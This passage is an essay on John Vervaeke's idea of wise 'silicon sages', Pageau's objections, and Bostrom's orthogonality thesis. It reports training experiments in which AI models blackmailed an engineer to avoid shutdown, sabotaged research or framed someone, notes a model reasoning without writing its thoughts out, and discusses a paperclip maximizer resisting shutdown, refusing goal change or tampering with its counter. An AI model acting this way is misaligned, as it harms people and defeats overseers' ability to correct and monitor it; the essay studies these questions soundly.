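Jonathan Pageau, an Orthodox Christian artist who speaks about religious symbolism, doubts that the companies building AI could produce a sage. He thinks greed drives them, and he calls the force behind it Mammon. He says Facebook wanted people's attention so it could show them ads, and ended up stirring up rage that even its staff hadn't foreseen. He thinks warnings make little difference to the race to build AI, and notes that Elon Musk called OpenAI extremely dangerous and then built a rival.

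Vervaeke agreed about the pressures but said that some people inside the companies were listening and trying to interest their colleagues in his approach. He put the chance of success below 70 per cent but well above zero. He expects costly failures to make self-correction worth paying for, but investors could be content with a machine that corrects the mistakes that cost them money and not the ones that harm everyone else.

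Pageau also argued that whatever people make derives from their own consciousness, so AI can only extend some people's power or live off our minds like a parasite. He rejected the comparison of AI to children, because children come from our nature and we don't construct them. Vervaeke answered that parents make their children culturally as well as biologically. He added that many of his students now surpass him and come back wanting to give something in return.

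Vervaeke has the stronger argument here, since a student can outgrow the people who shaped them. Pageau's point about motives is harder to answer. It gives people a reason not to align machines with their makers' wishes, and avoiding that kind of alignment is part of what Vervaeke recommends, but the same makers would choose the machines' mentors.

Finally, Pageau fears idolatry. His daughter's school sent her a Quebec government survey asking whether students would confide in AI counsellors, on the grounds that an AI has no human prejudices. He thinks that people who put AI above themselves will really be submitting to whoever controls it. Vervaeke shares the worry and says he chose the phrase "silicon sages" to make clear that nobody should build gods. He imagines machines that are humble before the same truths as we are and belong to a community with us. But their humility wouldn't stop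 people from worshipping them, since two of his three examples of sages, Jesus and the Buddha, have been objects of devotion for centuries.

### Evidence from training AI models

Vervaeke's choice between programming and mentoring leaves out training, which is how developers shape a language model's behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of training at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They tested whether models would misbehave in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, or the base models behind them.

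They first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas. Across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), this reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then used examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Nearly tripling the amount of this training cut it to about 1 per cent.

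A much smaller set of examples did equally well. In these, the AI gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma and was never tempted itself. The set contained 3 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), compared with about 85 million in the largest set of direct examples. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misbehaviour in a broader automated audit, whereas Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in such audits.

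In another experiment, they trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. Some of the stories showed characters handling self-criticism or staying calm in hard conversations. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In related experiments, the benefits of constitutional training lasted through later training with rewards.

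These results favour the part of Vervaeke's view that resembles ordinary good teaching, since models learned more from reasons than from examples of correct behaviour alone. They fit less well with his claim that people must first become wiser. People wrote the constitution, but much of the improvement came from Claude revising its own answers to fit it better when the advice examples were made. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent.

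Some evidence also suggests that the models hadn't fully internalized these values. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

Jack Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a researcher's overall judgment rather than an experimental result, but it is compatible with the earlier results, in which some methods carried over well and others didn't. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at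 solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That would make mentoring harder, because a mentor who knows a student only through conversation could miss what the student is thinking.

Neither study tests Vervaeke's own proposal. The models don't maintain themselves as living things do, so by his standard they can't care about anything. Anthropic also trained them towards values people had chosen. To produce the most effective of the direct examples, the researchers told the model to argue against rules it found unjust but leave the final decision to humans. A closer test would be to train a model only to inquire honestly and admit its limits, then see how it treats people without being told to consider them.

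## Whether the argument refutes the orthogonality thesis

Vervaeke expects a machine that becomes rational to become humble and caring too. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for an enormously intelligent machine that wants something pointless or terrible. These claims don't obviously conflict, because Vervaeke is talking about rationality and Bostrom about intelligence.

Bostrom (2012) holds in *The Superintelligent Will* that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, with nearly every point on the graph representing a possible agent.

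The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple mind might lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that wanted to become stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Otherwise, a superintelligence could devote itself to counting grains of sand or be a paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips.

### What is possible, easy or likely

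The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, not how likely each is to exist. Bostrom notes in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might be hard in practice. He also thinks it is probably easier to build one that only wants to calculate pi than one that values human welfare, but this is a guess about engineering and doesn't follow from the thesis. Which agents are likely to appear also depends on what developers try to build and how well their methods work.

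In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the Alignment Forum, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak version of the thesis from a strong one. The weak version is that for any achievable goal, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong version is that such an agent needn't be any more complicated or defective than one with a sensible goal. To support the strong version, he imagines aliens who offer us a million dollars for every paperclip. We would have no special trouble working out how to make lots of them, and we would still remember to grow food. He argues that an AI could do the same planning without any payment, simply because it wanted the paperclips.

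Neither version of the orthogonality thesis implies that AI will turn out badly. Yudkowsky notes that the thesis also allows for a kind AI, which must at least be possible for Vervaeke's silicon sages to exist.

### Where Vervaeke and Bostrom agree

Vervaeke doesn't seem to have addressed the orthogonality thesis by name. On Into the Impossible, Keating brought up Bostrom's paperclip problem and suggested that it ignores physical limits, since a planet has only so much metal. Bostrom's answer, in his paper, is that a superintelligence could send self-copying probes to mine other planets. Vervaeke replied to Keating by discussing whether people will choose to give machines bodies and real needs, and didn't mention orthogonality. The list of people and ideas accompanying Vervaeke's 2025 lecture includes Stanovich but not Bostrom. Any comparison must therefore be inferred from Vervaeke's criteria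 for rationality, and he might not accept the result.

Vervaeke agrees with Bostrom that we can't assume a superintelligence would have the traits people associate with wisdom, such as curiosity, benevolence and humility, because he believes wisdom has to be cultivated. Stanovich's finding that clever people are often irrational fits this view, although it is mostly evidence about how well people reason, not about whether their aims are good.

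Vervaeke also fears powerful machines. He said on Climbing Mount Sophia that they might kill us without intending to, because they would be "indifferent to everything". Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, by contrast, cares about making paperclips, and it would harm us on purpose if we were using metal it needed or might switch it off. Giving a machine something to care about would remove the indifference that worries Vervaeke, but it could lead the machine to harm us deliberately, as Bostrom fears.

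### How rational is a paperclip maximizer?

The orthogonality thesis seems to conflict with Vervaeke's claim to Pageau that nobody can make a machine more rational, rather than just more intelligent, without also making it more caring and humble. A superintelligent paperclip maximizer would be a counterexample to this claim if it met his other standards for rationality.

A paperclip maximizer would seek the truth about anything that affected the supply of paperclips. Suppose it has to choose between two mines. One will yield 100 tonnes of iron. The other is equally likely to yield 180 tonnes or nothing, an average of 90, so without more information the machine picks the first. A survey would reveal whether the second mine has any iron. Half the time the machine would then dig there and get 180 tonnes, and the other half it would use the first mine and get 100, for an average of 140. The survey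 is therefore worth up to 40 tonnes of iron to the machine.

This is the standard way to calculate the value of information, and Bostrom points out that it assigns no value to a fact that will never change a decision. If the surveyors dug up the fossil of an unknown animal, the machine would have no reason to identify it unless the answer could lead to more paperclips. The machine values truth only as a means, whereas Vervaeke wants an agent that also values truth as an end. The machine might even discard knowledge it no longer needed. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself there for life and digests part of its own brain.

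The maximizer would also correct its errors, perhaps to excess. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it had made them, it might use its spare resources to recount them repeatedly in case it had made a mistake. The maximizer would have reason to examine its methods of thinking as well as its conclusions, because a bad method would leave it with fewer paperclips later. But it would ignore errors that didn't affect how many paperclips it made. A shrewd bookmaker can lead someone with inconsistent beliefs about probability into bets that are bound to lose money overall. Bostrom notes that an agent who never expects to meet such a bookmaker has little reason to make those beliefs consistent.

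It is less clear that the maximizer would deceive itself the way people do when they want something to be true. A false belief about paperclips would not help it, because its goal is to make paperclips, not to believe that they exist. A badly designed machine might instead be built to maximize the number on its paperclip counter, which would give it an incentive to tamper with the counter.

The maximizer could also know its limits. It would keep spare factories in case its forecasts were wrong, and it could accept that it understood very little of the universe. Vervaeke would probably deny that this was humility, which for him includes something like reverence, because the maximizer would treat its ignorance as an obstacle to production.

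A paperclip maximizer would do worst at questioning its goal. Yudkowsky compares it to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he would foresee the murders and not want them to happen. The maximizer would likewise refuse to become benevolent, because it would then make fewer paperclips. Bostrom allows that an agent might change a final goal so that others would trust it to keep its bargains, or because it already wanted to become more compassionate. But it would still judge the change by the goals it had at the time.

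People can criticize their goals partly because they have many of them. A smoker can weigh her craving against her wish to see her grandchildren grow up. A paperclip maximizer could ask whether paperclips are worth wanting, but it could judge the answer only by the number of paperclips. Vervaeke thinks rational agents must examine what they care about, so he would call the maximizer irrational, however well it checked its forecasts.

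### Why irrational machines could still be skilful

Bostrom anticipated this reply. He framed the thesis in terms of intelligence because some philosophers use "rationality" for something richer, which may include having reasonable goals. They can deny that the maximizer is fully rational, but it could still plan and act with great skill, and that skill matters more for predicting what it will do than whether we call it rational. Yudkowsky similarly argues that if a machine can build Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that surround a star to capture its energy, defining it as unintelligent won't make it less powerful.

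The argument therefore doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom states it. Vervaeke's claim to Pageau applies only to machines that move from intelligence to rationality, and the maximizer would have no reason to do so.

Vervaeke does contradict the thesis when he uses "intelligence" in his stricter sense, which covers only living things. Every intelligent agent would then have to care about its own survival, so a machine that would let itself be melted down for paperclips wouldn't count as intelligent. But this is only a dispute about the word unless machines that aren't alive are also worse at planning. Even an artificial organism that looked after itself could want to fill the world with paperclips.

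### Could caring make an agent more capable?

Vervaeke's best option is to argue that the maximizer would be less capable as well as less rational. The calculation about the mines was easy because somebody had already listed the mines, the possible yields and the option of a survey. In an open-ended situation, an agent has to notice its options for itself. Vervaeke told Keating that we call people wise when they can pick out what matters in situations that are complex, ill-defined and new. He told Schindler and Pageau that doing this can't be cold calculation, because to find something relevant is to care about it. If he is right, an agent that didn't care might follow every rule for checking its work and still miss an important error.

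A love of truth might be especially useful. A curious machine would study the fossil that the maximizer would have thrown away, and might learn from it that the rock was a kind that often contains iron.

Yudkowsky replies that if we can see that electromagnetism is worth studying before anyone knows its uses, a machine that plans at least as well as we do can see it too. It would then study electromagnetism to make more paperclips, and its lack of curiosity would not put it at a disadvantage. It could likewise set aside some of its resources for examining odd fossils.

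But the machine would also have to decide which oddities to examine. This is harder than setting aside a budget for examining them, and Vervaeke could say that an agent without curiosity would be bad at it. Yudkowsky's reply assumes a machine that already plans as well as we do, so it can't show that anyone could build such a machine without giving it curiosity.

The story about the aliens has a similar gap. People who made paperclips for money would still have their curiosity, their fear of failure and their plans for spending the money, so the story doesn't show that a mind that wanted only paperclips could plan as well as they could. Yudkowsky accepts that the strong version of the thesis could be false. It would be false, for example, if an agent could keep wanting paperclips only because a mental defect hid how pointless they were, and that defect also made it less intelligent than an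 agent that worked for pay.

Vervaeke would still have to say what an agent must care about to be capable. A paperclip maximizer depends on accurate forecasts as much as any scientist does, so the claim that indifferent agents miss their own errors applies more to language models than to the maximizer. To refute the strong version of the orthogonality thesis, he would have to show that wanting truth for its own sake gives an agent an advantage that wanting paperclips doesn't. Even then, a machine might want both, in which case it would be an excellent scientist and would still turn us into paperclips.

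Experiments could test part of this. Researchers could train two groups of agents with the same computing power, rewarding one group only for completing tasks and the other for making discoveries as well. They would tell the first group that exploring is often useful. They would then plant a false assumption in what both groups had learned and give them unfamiliar, open-ended problems. If the agents rewarded for discoveries found the false assumption more often, and kept their lead as both groups became more capable, that would support Vervaeke. If the lead disappeared, that would suggest a good planner can work out when to be curious. Vervaeke could still object that a reward for discoveries isn't the same as caring, so a full test of his view would have to wait for artificial life.

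If some goals turn out to be incompatible with high intelligence, they could include good ones. Morpheus, Yudkowsky and Bensinger report a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in the revision history of *Orthogonality Thesis*, though they aren't sure they are quoting him correctly. He thought it possible, though not the most likely outcome, that powerful AIs could keep only certain goals when they reflected on themselves, and that human-friendly goals might not be among them. One reason would be that developers can properly supervise only goals that depend directly on what an AI senses. The orthogonality thesis would then be false, and we would be worse off than if it were true.

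### The argument from moral realism

Some moral realists, who believe there are objective facts about what is right or worthwhile, attack the thesis in another way. They use an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom also discusses. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this is irrational. The realists add that if the man were intelligent enough, he would see that pain matters just as much on a Tuesday, and would change his mind. They think a superintelligence would likewise see that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't.

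Bostrom says the man needn't be unintelligent, since he could plan flawlessly around his strange preference, but takes no side on whether the man is irrational. Even if there are moral facts, a superintelligence might lack a faculty needed to understand them fully, or have other desires strong enough to override them. Yudkowsky adds that the maximizer could predict exactly what people would say about goodness without ever using the idea to decide what to do.

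Vervaeke's argument starts instead from an agent's need to correct itself, and he doesn't expect intelligence alone to lead an agent to the good. A realist who accepts the argument from Parfit's example could hope that AI will become morally better as it becomes more intelligent, but Vervaeke thinks it will become more dangerous unless people also teach it to care.

Vervaeke may have more to offer to Parfit's man than to the maximizer. One chapter of the 2025 lecture is titled "Wisdom: Aligning Multiple Selves and Temporal Scales", and the man's selves are in conflict. On Monday he cheerfully arranges a painful operation for the next day, but on Tuesday he minds pain as much as anyone and wishes he hadn't. He would lose this strange preference if his Monday self took his Tuesday self seriously. The maximizer has no such conflict to resolve, because it wants paperclips on both days.
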